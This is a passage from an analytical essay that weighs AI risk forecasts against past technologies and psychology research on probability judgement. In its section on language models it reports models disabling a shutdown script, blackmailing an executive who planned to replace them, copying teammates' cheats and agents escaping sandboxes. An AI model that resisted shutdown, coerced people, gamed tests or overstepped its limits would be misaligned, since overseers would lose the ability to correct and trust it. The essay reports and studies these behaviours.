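Liu and colleagues found that their world model judged ordinary plans reasonably well but did no better than chance on plans optimised to score well on it. Given eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for a random guess. Given eight optimised plans, it picked the best one 12 percent of the time. They therefore trained another network on recorded movements to propose plans, and used the world model only to choose between them. This gave a lower true error than the longer search. It is a small example of the mixture of imitation and search that Greenblatt expects, although the network imitated a simulated ant in a maze, not a person.

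Most of these experiments measured whether the planner reached its goal, not whether it acted safely, but some safety tests exist. Kim and colleagues checked both each candidate plan and the final average, because the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. For example, if one route passes to the left of a pillar and another to the right, their average can hit it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of episodes ended in a violation, even though its planner had explicit safety constraints. Most of those violations followed plans that the model had marked as unsafe, which the system used because it had no fallback. The tests covered two simple tasks with 30 episodes for each setting, so the exact rate means little, but they show that such a planner needs a fallback.

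Wang and colleagues draw on 163 works and find no established procedure for checking whether a planner ranks dangerous plans as an independent judge would. They also warn that models such as MuZero's, which predict only what matters for the task, may leave out facts that matter for safety. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that world models struggle with new goals even when the training data covered the relevant states and actions separately, so testers cannot assume that a model that works for one goal will work for another. None of the planners in these experiments had anyone to deceive, so the experiments did not test deception, the behaviour Byrnes worries about most.

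### Kindness and its absence in human brains

Human brains provide much richer evidence, since they run the kind of algorithm that a brain-like AGI would copy. Most people are kind at least some of the time, but a minority show the persistent lack of empathy and guilt that psychologists call psychopathy.

The size of this minority depends on how psychologists measure psychopathy. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopathic. For studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the figure was 1.2 percent. A trained assessor scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of the checklist's 20 traits, and the usual North American threshold is 30 out of 40. Other studies use self-report questionnaires with their own thresholds. Psychopathic traits come in degrees, so more people count as psychopaths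 when the threshold is lower. The estimates were also higher for men than for women, and higher in workplaces than in the wider community.

Both figures describe people, who nearly all inherit much the same social drives and grow up among other people. A brain-like AGI would have whatever drives its developers gave it, so neither figure is the chance that it would be callous. The figures do show that a human brain can learn a language, hold down a job and understand other people without caring much about them. That supports Byrnes's claim that a mind can be intelligent without being kind, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen in machines.

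Experiments on mice give a better idea of where social drives come from. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard destroyed a group of cells at the front of the hypothalamus, and both male and female mice became much worse parents. Activating the same cells in males that would normally attack pups made them less aggressive. In 2011, David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech stimulated cells in another part of the hypothalamus, which caused male mice to attack females and even inanimate objects. More recently, according to Asterisk, Dulac's group found hypothalamic circuits behind a kind of loneliness, and Anderson's found a circuit that helps control mating.

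All these cells lie in what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, so the results fit his theory that specific, inherited circuits supply social motives. They don't establish that such circuits supply human compassion, because a mouse might look after pups without caring how they feel, and people can care about strangers they have only read about.

Byrnes proposes a way for an inherited circuit to come to respond to an idea like that. He thinks the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, called Thought Assessors, that each learn to anticipate one reaction of the steering subsystem. Asterisk uses laughter as an example. A baby laughs when something slightly alarming, such as tickling, happens in a safe setting. A predictor for laughter starts with inputs from many neurons, strengthens those that help it predict the laugh and weakens the rest. As the child learns more, the useful inputs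 come to include abstract ideas, and eventually a joke can set off a reaction that began with tickling. If compassion works in the same way, the genome doesn't need to specify in advance which neurons will represent a stranger in distress, and a programmer might not need to either.

This would get round the problem of writing reward code before the machine has any concepts, but the details are still largely untested. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts the inherited instructions, and this is some evidence for the theory. The same finding is a little discouraging for engineers, because even if the code for compassion is as short as Byrnes guesses, researchers have to find it among the instructions for hunger, sleep, body temperature and everything else.

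Optimists and pessimists can therefore cite the same mouse evidence. If parenting depends on a small group of cells, kindness may have a compact mechanism that engineers could copy or just as easily leave out. Nobody can currently write this mechanism as code. Asterisk, which is hopeful about this research, expects that testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

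Even a perfect copy of the human brain might not stay kind if nobody could punish it, since human kindness developed among people of roughly equal strength who could punish one another for cruelty. The closest human evidence is the record of absolute rulers, which is not reassuring, although people who seize absolute power were probably not typical to begin with.

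## Records of systems judged before and after they were built

Nobody can check the predictions about brain-like AGI yet, because it hasn't been built. But people have often predicted how other new technologies would behave before building them, and their mistakes are on record. Language models are the closest case, because researchers argued about AI of roughly this ability for years before it existed.

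### The broom and the cauldron

In April 2017 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a talk he had given at Google on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* borrows a scene from the film Fantasia, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom with this score:

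U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The program predicts the score of each available action and picks one with a high expected score. The broom fills the cauldron, keeps fetching water and floods the workshop. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI.

Soares gave two reasons. First, Mickey's score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop and nobody getting killed. Soares subtracts 10 points for a flood and a million for a death. Second, the broom maximises its expected score. Even if it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it slightly surer, and the score doesn't penalise the extra effort, so a goal that looked modest becomes open-ended.

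Mickey can't rely on switching the broom off, because a broom that is off may score less. Soares and his colleagues had tried giving the machine just enough extra score for being shut down to make it indifferent to the button. It then had no reason to tamper with the button, but also no reason to keep the button working, and might delete the code that referred to it.

By 2023 anybody could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for help with a chore and get an answer that avoided flooding the house, without having to ask for that. Soares's broom, which floods the house, was too pessimistic a picture of the first widely useful general AI. But Soares was describing a program that searches for high-scoring actions, whereas GPT-4 mostly imitates people. He may have been right about that kind of program, and his mistake, if he made one, was to suppose that AI as capable as GPT-4 would work that way.

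Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, would be much closer to the broom than GPT-4 is. The good behavior of language models therefore does little to refute the same argument about a machine whose behavior comes entirely from reward. It does show that people can reason carefully about one design while developers build another.

The broom example has seemed less far-fetched since 2025. Developers have trained models to persist at long tasks, and some models, like OpenAI's escaped agents and GPT-6.1 Astra, have overstepped their limits. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. Soares had predicted this for any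 system that earns its score by finishing a task. However, none of these agents seems to have misunderstood its instructions, and later models such as Mythos 5.2 usually accepted failure rather than leave a sandbox.

### A predictor without goals

Other people expected language models to be more neutral than they turned out to be. *Simulators* (2022), a widely read post by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which determine how a situation unfolds without preferring any outcome. On this view, the model might write the words of a character who wanted something without wanting anything itself. Many people repeated a cruder version, that a language model only predicts the next word and so can't be pursuing a goal.

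The simulator view is a fair account of pretraining, but companies then trained the predictors by reinforcement learning and gave them e-mail accounts. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into a simulated company, where they could read that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and it had not seen such behavior in real use. A defender of the simulator view could say that the models were playing a cornered character, as a novelist would, but the executive would still have received the blackmail e-mail.

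Soares was also too optimistic about human-like desires in AI. In the same talk, he called the concern that AI would spontaneously develop desires such as a hunger for power "misplaced", because a machine could outdo us at science without resembling us any more than an airplane resembles a bird. Developers then built their most capable systems by training them on human writing, which includes a great deal about wanting power and not wanting to die. Someone who relied on the talk in 2017 would have worried too much about literal-minded machines and too little about machines that behave like people under pressure. Soares made both errors because he had a different kind of machine in mind.

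### What GPT-4 counted against

Some people thought GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment, but the researchers mostly disagreed. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes three things that people in the dispute had conflated, and argues on that basis that GPT-4 should have made the researchers more optimistic.

An AI understands human values if its picture of the world includes them. MIRI always expected an advanced AI to do this, as Barnett acknowledges at the start. An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them. Value identification, MIRI's term, falls between the two and means having a function that people can consult and that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding isn't enough for this, because an AI that understands human values might lie or say nothing.

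Barnett's claim was only about value identification. He cited an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, imagines a genie that gets your mother out of a burning building in a way you would never have wanted, and a 2016 paper in which Soares said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In the cauldron talk, Soares treated learning the right objective and getting the machine to pursue it as separate problems, both critical. GPT-4 could answer ethical questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, in words anyone could read. Barnett concluded that something like it would soon serve as an adequate value function, and that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had said.

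Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. The old documents give him some support. In a footnote to his talk, Soares warned that an AI could learn a lot about human language and concepts without any of it becoming part of its objective, so he can hardly have thought that a machine with common sense would be safe.

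MIRI's researchers were wrong, however, about when AI would come to understand language. In 2010 somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." His colleague Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early. Barnett suspects that this mistake explains much of the old pessimism. If machines learned to understand us only just before they could overpower us, nobody would have time to use that understanding. Developers have instead had several years, and they use language models every day to judge other models' behaviour.

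A powerful search might still find plans that such a judge overrates. Barnett answers that it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and that Yudkowsky's essays had not demanded it. This answers the question of what the essays meant well, but it doesn't help an engineer whose machine has found a flaw in the function.

Vaid's experiments on cheating happen to test both Barnett's position and MIRI's. His AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, yet agents told not to cheat often copied their teammates anyway. Barnett looks right here that models can identify cheating, and MIRI looks right that this ability doesn't motivate them to avoid it. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest in the same set-up, so training can apparently produce both the ability and the motivation, at least on programming problems.

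Developers of a brain-like AGI could also use a language model's judgement in the reward function, which nobody could have done in 2017. The reward code could then draw on a concept of kindness from the start, though Byrnes's objection to learned rewards would still apply.

### Reactors on paper and at sea

The record for older technologies is longer. Hyman Rickover headed the naval reactors branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission when officials choosing between reactor designs were getting conflicting advice. In *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*, Rickover (1953) blamed this on a failure to distinguish academic reactors from practical ones. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, and it needs very little development, but nobody is building it. A practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is very expensive, large, heavy and complicated, and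 it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion.

Both of Rickover's lists could describe the same reactor, a few years apart. Everyone can see a practical designer's mistakes, including ones that an academic designer could have erased. Rickover also thought that officials heard too much from academic designers, who had more time to talk and didn't yet know enough to be worried. In AI, though, information from the practical side is easy to find, because developers publish hundreds of pages about their models' faults.

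A longer version of the text, *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, gives the example of a typical academic reactor that would get at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat from each ton of fuel, in water at 600 °F. No real fuel element of that type had passed 4,000, and eight years of work had failed to produce really satisfactory cladding even for water at 200 °F. An editor's note adds that reactors now get more than 60,000, far above the academic figure that was out of reach in 1953.

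Rickover had his own reactors to build, so he was not neutral. His test also can't help anyone choose between unbuilt designs, because it gives the same result for all of them, good or bad. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* reprints the memo as a caution about molten salt, thorium, traveling wave and several other reactors at once, and the caution may be fair for all of them.

NR-HA's *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor* describes how the Navy chose between two of its own reactor designs by building both. A submarine reactor cooled by liquid sodium would run hotter than one cooled by pressurised water, so it would get more miles from the same fuel, and its low pressure would save weight. The engineers knew that sodium burns in air, becomes intensely radioactive in the reactor and freezes at about 200 °F. By early 1955 the sodium prototype was two years behind the water-cooled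 one and still unreliable. It leaked that summer, as did the sodium plant in the submarine Seawolf a year later. The sodium reactor's faster neutrons also turned out to be less efficient at causing fission, which offset some of the fuel saving.

In November 1956 Rickover told the Commission that he would replace Seawolf's sodium-cooled reactor with a water-cooled one. He later told Congress that sodium was "too dangerous for a ship", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium*. Seawolf went on to steam 71,611 miles on its sodium plant, including one voyage of 60 days under water. The design worked, but the Navy dropped it because water-cooled reactors worked better. Most of the sodium plant's drawbacks were documented from the start, but nobody could have predicted from those documents how much trouble each would cause.

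### Estimates for pioneer plants

Seawolf is only one project, but *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants, most of which used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the study because the US Department of Energy wanted to know how far to trust the estimates for synthetic fuel. The researchers compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and decisions to change a plant's size or products.

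The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the final cost, so 100 would be a perfect estimate.

| Time of the estimate | Range that estimators usually expected | Actual average | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60–140 | 49 | 27–72 |
| Second early estimate | 70–130 | 62 | 40–85 |
| End of project definition | 80–120 | 78 | 63–92 |
| Engineering partly done | 90–110 | 83 | 71–95 |
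| Engineering nearly done | 95–105 | 93 | 85–101 |

Cost estimates were too low at every stage, and the earliest were less than half the true cost, although people usually expected estimates to be uncertain but right on average. Merrow and colleagues found that most of the variation in the error depended on how much of the technology was new, how well the company had defined the project and how complex the plant was. Inflation and regulation, which managers tended to blame, were not the main causes. An estimator with few details leaves things out, and fixing a problem that engineers discover later nearly always means buying something, such as a unit to remove impurities or a more expensive alloy.

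The finished plants also produced less than their designers had promised. In the second half-year after start-up they averaged 72 percent of design capacity. Nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent, and the rest averaged 66. Four facts about a plant accounted for about 90 percent of the variation:

Output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of process steps that were new in commercial use. B is the percentage of the equations for heat and material flow that engineers could base on data from earlier plants. W is a rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. S is 1 for a plant that mainly processed solids and 0 otherwise. For a liquids plant with a W of 2, the formula gives about 101 percent of capacity if no steps are new and B is 70, and 58 percent if three steps are new and B is 30.

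RAND concluded that cost and performance estimates unduly favour the more technically advanced and less defined project, so planners shouldn't directly compare systems at different stages of development. This conclusion closely fits the comparison of language models with unbuilt brain-like AI. Chemical companies made the mistake of unequal scrutiny even with their own money at stake, and RAND found no sign that they got better at avoiding it over about 12 years. When a project went badly, people often blamed its peculiar circumstances and were confident that it wouldn't happen again.

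A project can be worth doing even if its cost estimate was far too low. Merrow and colleagues point out that an innovative plant may cost much less than the technology it replaces, even after its estimated cost has risen. Likewise, a brain-like AGI could be safer than a language model even if it had many faults that its designers never mentioned.

### Drugs after approval

Safety problems can be harder to see than cost overruns, because they can stay hidden even after a product has passed its tests. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010, according to the abstract in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had a new safety problem that led to an FDA safety communication, a boxed warning or withdrawal from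 the market. For half of these, the first such event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

According to The Hospitalist, drug trials miss some harms mainly because most of the trials on which approval depends enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. After approval, millions of people may take the drug for years. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and 500 people take it in a trial, there is a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them will be seriously harmed.

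The share of drugs with a safety problem depends on what counts as a problem. Only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals, so nearly all the drugs stayed in use, with better information about their risks. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counts ordinary new warnings as safety actions. It reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action and that two left the market for safety reasons.

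Language models are much like approved drugs: they have passed some tests, many people use them, and people keep finding problems with them. A brain-like AGI is more like a compound that nobody has yet given to a patient. In 2014 Michael Hay and colleagues found that only about one in ten drugs that entered human trials won approval. Many of the others failed because they didn't work rather than because they did harm, but each had looked promising enough for somebody to pay for the trial.

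### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, seemed more dangerous when it was only planned than it turned out to be. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people.

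In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was potential and that hardly anyone had data on it. They based their argument on the design of experiments that they themselves wanted to do.

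About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. They wanted researchers to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976, and that summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to go to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to satisfy the rules, and discovered afterwards that contamination had led them to clone the rat gene instead.

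Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to test the assumptions behind the fear. The standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, had lived in culture for decades. In 1975 E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, working separately in Britain, reported that when volunteers swallowed it, the bacteria usually disappeared within days and seldom passed their DNA to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because it lacked too many of the other traits such a germ needs. The same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that a cell must remove before it can use the gene. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so an ordinary animal gene generally does nothing in *E. coli*.

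Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH then tried something close to the feared experiment. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some forms of the joined DNA could infect mice when injected, but much less efficiently than the virus itself. When the results appeared in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in Nature that the experiments had not covered all the risks. The NIH had already relaxed its rules once by then, and by the early 1980s most ordinary experiments needed only basic precautions.

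The alarming argument had left out the feebleness of the laboratory strain, which made the work safer. In the pioneer plants, what estimators left out nearly always made matters worse. An incomplete description can therefore make a technology sound either better or worse than it is. A writer who says that brain-like AGI must be worse than it sounds, because new technology always is, has generalised from the wrong kind of case.

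The safety record of recombinant DNA research is a limited precedent. Scientists did the early work under precautions, so the lack of accidents doesn't show that the work would have been safe without them. The reassuring experiments were on the K-12 strain of E. coli, and they don't show what would happen if someone deliberately altered a dangerous germ. Researchers could also test the feared hazard separately, in mice, before anyone used the technique widely. Reinforcement learning agents and small planners allow similar tests for brain-like AGI, but an AI system, unlike a bacterium, might behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

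### How cases enter the record

Some of these cases are easier to find than others. A failure that costs a billion dollars leads to an inquiry, and a false alarm like the one over recombinant DNA is remembered at anniversary conferences. A design that a company quietly dropped before building it gets neither. There is no way to count how many of these abandoned designs would have worked well or how many would have been disasters.

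Records of systems judged both before and after they were built favour stories of disappointment. People usually build designs that look good, so the results can much more easily fall short of expectations than exceed them. A design that looks dangerous is usually not built, so nobody finds out whether the fear was justified. Recombinant DNA is an exception because its potential benefits were so great that scientists kept going.

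Even unbiased estimates lead to some disappointment when the lowest one is chosen. Suppose ten designs would each cost $100 million, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If a company always builds the design with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $69 million, and the company will conclude that its estimators are too optimistic. This effect probably contributed to RAND's figures, because companies tended to keep a project in research when its early estimate was high. It can't be the whole explanation, since the error also depended strongly on how new the technology was. Picking the safest-sounding of several AI designs is likely to lead to the same kind of disappointment.

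RAND's sample is still much better than a collection of the worst cases. The companies picked the plants, but RAND asked them not to choose any plant solely because its cost or performance had differed greatly from expectations. RAND also left out estimates that managers had ordered their staff to reduce, which were usually even less accurate. The record on language models is weaker in this respect. Barnett chose his quotations after seeing GPT-4, his critics chose theirs after reading him, and both had years of essays to choose from.

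Even a perfect sample of cost overruns would be weak evidence about alignment. Items left out of a cost estimate all raise the final cost, but a missed fact about how a machine learns could make it either kinder or more ruthless than predicted. People seeking funding also have a reason to understate costs, while people who warn about AI may have a reason to overstate danger. And a company can pay for an overrun and build a better second plant, but recovering and trying again may not be possible after a serious alignment failure. If a brain-like AGI followed the pattern of the pioneer plants exactly, it would cost about twice its first estimate and do 72 percent of what its designers had promised, but we could not infer its goals from either figure.

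## Psychology experiments on judging familiar and unfamiliar options

The cost estimators in RAND's study left things out of their plans for new plants, and managers kept trusting the estimates. Psychology experiments suggest the managers did so partly because people who read an incomplete description seldom notice how much is missing.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of systems too new to have a record of accidents. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people read a tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 delayed trips and estimated how many each branch had caused.

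Some participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. To account for the gap, they needed to count the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. The last column shows what the answer should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Percent given to "all other problems" | Percent needed |
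|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the gaps as everyone else. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "all other problems", while the two groups of students moved 16 and 28 percent. There were only sixteen mechanics, but knowing about cars probably helped them.

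In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened fault tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree. A reader who compares AI systems may make the same mistake. The tree for language models has branches for leaving a sandbox, copying a teammate's cheat and recognising a test. A brain-like AGI might have faults just as serious, but most of them would have to go under "all other problems", and the reader would probably underestimate the probability of that branch. LeCun's account of safety by construction may have seemed more convincing because of this.

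Psychologists disagree about the cause. Fischhoff and colleagues thought that people forget what they can't see. Another explanation is that people first divide the probability equally among the listed branches and then adjust too little. Each branch starts at about 14 percent if there are seven, but at 25 percent if there are four. Experiments support this explanation too. In experiments, the error shrinks as people learn more about the subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis make it.

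If the second explanation is right, people's judgments depend on the number of headings as well as the number of faults. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two led people to attribute more of the failures to the problems it covered. A developer who reports one weakness under five headings may therefore make its model look worse than a rival's model with the same weakness reported under one.

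In the 1990s, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues found similar neglect in judgements of consumer products. People who knew little about a type of product often formed strong opinions from a short description that left out important features. People were more likely to notice the gaps and moderate their opinions if they knew that type of product well or had seen a fuller description of a competing product.

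This limits how far the car experiment applies to AI. Someone who reads AMI's short statement about guardrails just after Google's fuller safety report on Gemini 4 Argon may well notice that the tests are missing. An investor or journalist who hears about the unbuilt system on its own should be more likely to overlook what is missing.

### Adding detail

Listing possibilities separately also changes how likely they seem. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In one experiment, people estimated a 58 percent chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the causes separately, giving 18 percent to cancer, 22 percent to heart attack and 33 percent to other natural causes. These add up to 73 percent, although they cover the same deaths.

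According to the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, when the alternative is A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is how strongly the evidence that comes to mind supports each description. Breaking a description into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises its support. Suppose somebody gives a support of 1 to "brain-like AGI causes a disaster" and 1 to "it doesn't", so the judged risk is 50 percent. A writer then describes three kinds of disaster, and each seems to deserve a support of 0.6. The total for disaster rises to 1.8 and the judged risk to 64 percent, although the reader has learned nothing new about the machine. Describing three kinds of good outcome, with 0.6 for each, would bring the risk back to 50 percent.

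The direction of the error therefore depends on which system's faults have been described in more detail. Researchers have identified the faults of language models one at a time, which should make these models look riskier than a system whose faults nobody has listed. Byrnes has explained how brain-like AGI might lie, exploit its reward or wait for a chance to betray people, which may make it look riskier to his readers. The explanations may still be correct. The experiments are only evidence that readers tend to give too much weight to possibilities that someone has spelled out.

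Doctors make this error about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". Another group had the same list plus appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 percent, although together these cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis got 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

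In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving it, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent. Physicians asked about an early death were too pessimistic, and those asked about a long life were too optimistic. AI experts on a panel who each assessed a single future might also overestimate its probability.

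The overestimation disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay when asked about survival, and the same patient a 21 percent chance of dying when asked about death, for a total of 99 percent. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate the possibilities specified to them, rather than whichever possibility they are evaluating.

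The effect extended to decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32 percent did when it also mentioned four more serious conditions, although nothing about the patient had changed. If regulators respond the same way, they will demand more precautions when they see a longer list of conceivable faults, even if there is no evidence for the added ones.

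In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) found the unpacking effect in 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people. They were more inclined to think that a missing person had left the search area if they had first considered five ways he could have done so. The extra detail may have been useful, since a planner who forgets about a road could send everyone to the wrong place. The experiments show that two descriptions produce different answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

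Unpacking can also lower the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the examples were typical of the category. Typical examples made no difference, and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. The original form of support theory can't account for this. A writer who illustrates the danger of AGI with an exotic weapon may therefore make disaster seem less likely than giving no example would.

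People can also assign too little probability to both sides of a comparison. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which the probabilities people give to all the possibilities add up to less than 100 percent. If some people judge how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judge the reverse, the two average answers add up to less than 100 percent. Most people know little about either liquid, so they see little support for either claim. The same could happen if people were asked whether brain-like AGI would be safer than language models. A low answer wouldn't show that the person thinks language models are safer, so a careful survey would ask half its participants the reverse question.

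### Stories with several steps

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than part of it, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Adding a step to a story can't make it more likely, because every step has to happen for the story to be true. In a list of ways to fail, any one item is enough to cause failure, so adding another can't make failure less likely.

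Researchers asked some students how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people during 1983. Other students judged the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood, although every flood of the second kind would also be one of the first kind. At a conference of forecasters, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations at 0.47 percent. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

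Accounts of AI disaster often describe a series of steps, each explaining the next: the machine learns a bad goal, hides it, escapes and takes control. Hopeful accounts also depend on several things happening together. LeCun's guardrails, for example, need good rules, accurate predictions and stability as the system learns. If each of three requirements has an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all three is 51 percent. Someone who reads a fluent account of the design might estimate a chance much closer to 80 percent.

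A determined critic can abuse the obvious remedy, which is to estimate each step and multiply. If people refuse to give any step more than 99 percent, anybody can bring a forecast down to 37 percent by dividing it into 100 steps. If they refuse to give any route to disaster less than 1 percent, 100 independent routes produce a risk of 63 percent. In both cases the result depends mostly on how many items are listed.

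### Watching a system fail

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer.

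A study of two American newspapers found a similar distortion in their coverage. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicide. Even after the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths, people's estimates correlated closely with the coverage (0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers). These correlations can't show whether newspapers shape people's beliefs or editors print what readers already worry about.

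Journalists report failures of language models, as they do homicides. They write about an agent that breaks into Hugging Face, but not about one that fixes a program and stops. Readers will therefore remember many failures of language models and none of brain-like AGI, which should make the unbuilt system look safer. But Slovic and colleagues add that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They report that leading recombinant DNA researchers soon regretted publicising the hypothetical dangers of that research. Someone who has spent years reading about rogue superintelligence may find it easier to imagine than any chatbot failure.

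In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran experiments resembling the comparison between tested and untested AI. People predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Before choosing, some of them watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes. Those who had watched were much less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even though the model was more accurate than the humans and many of those who watched had seen this.

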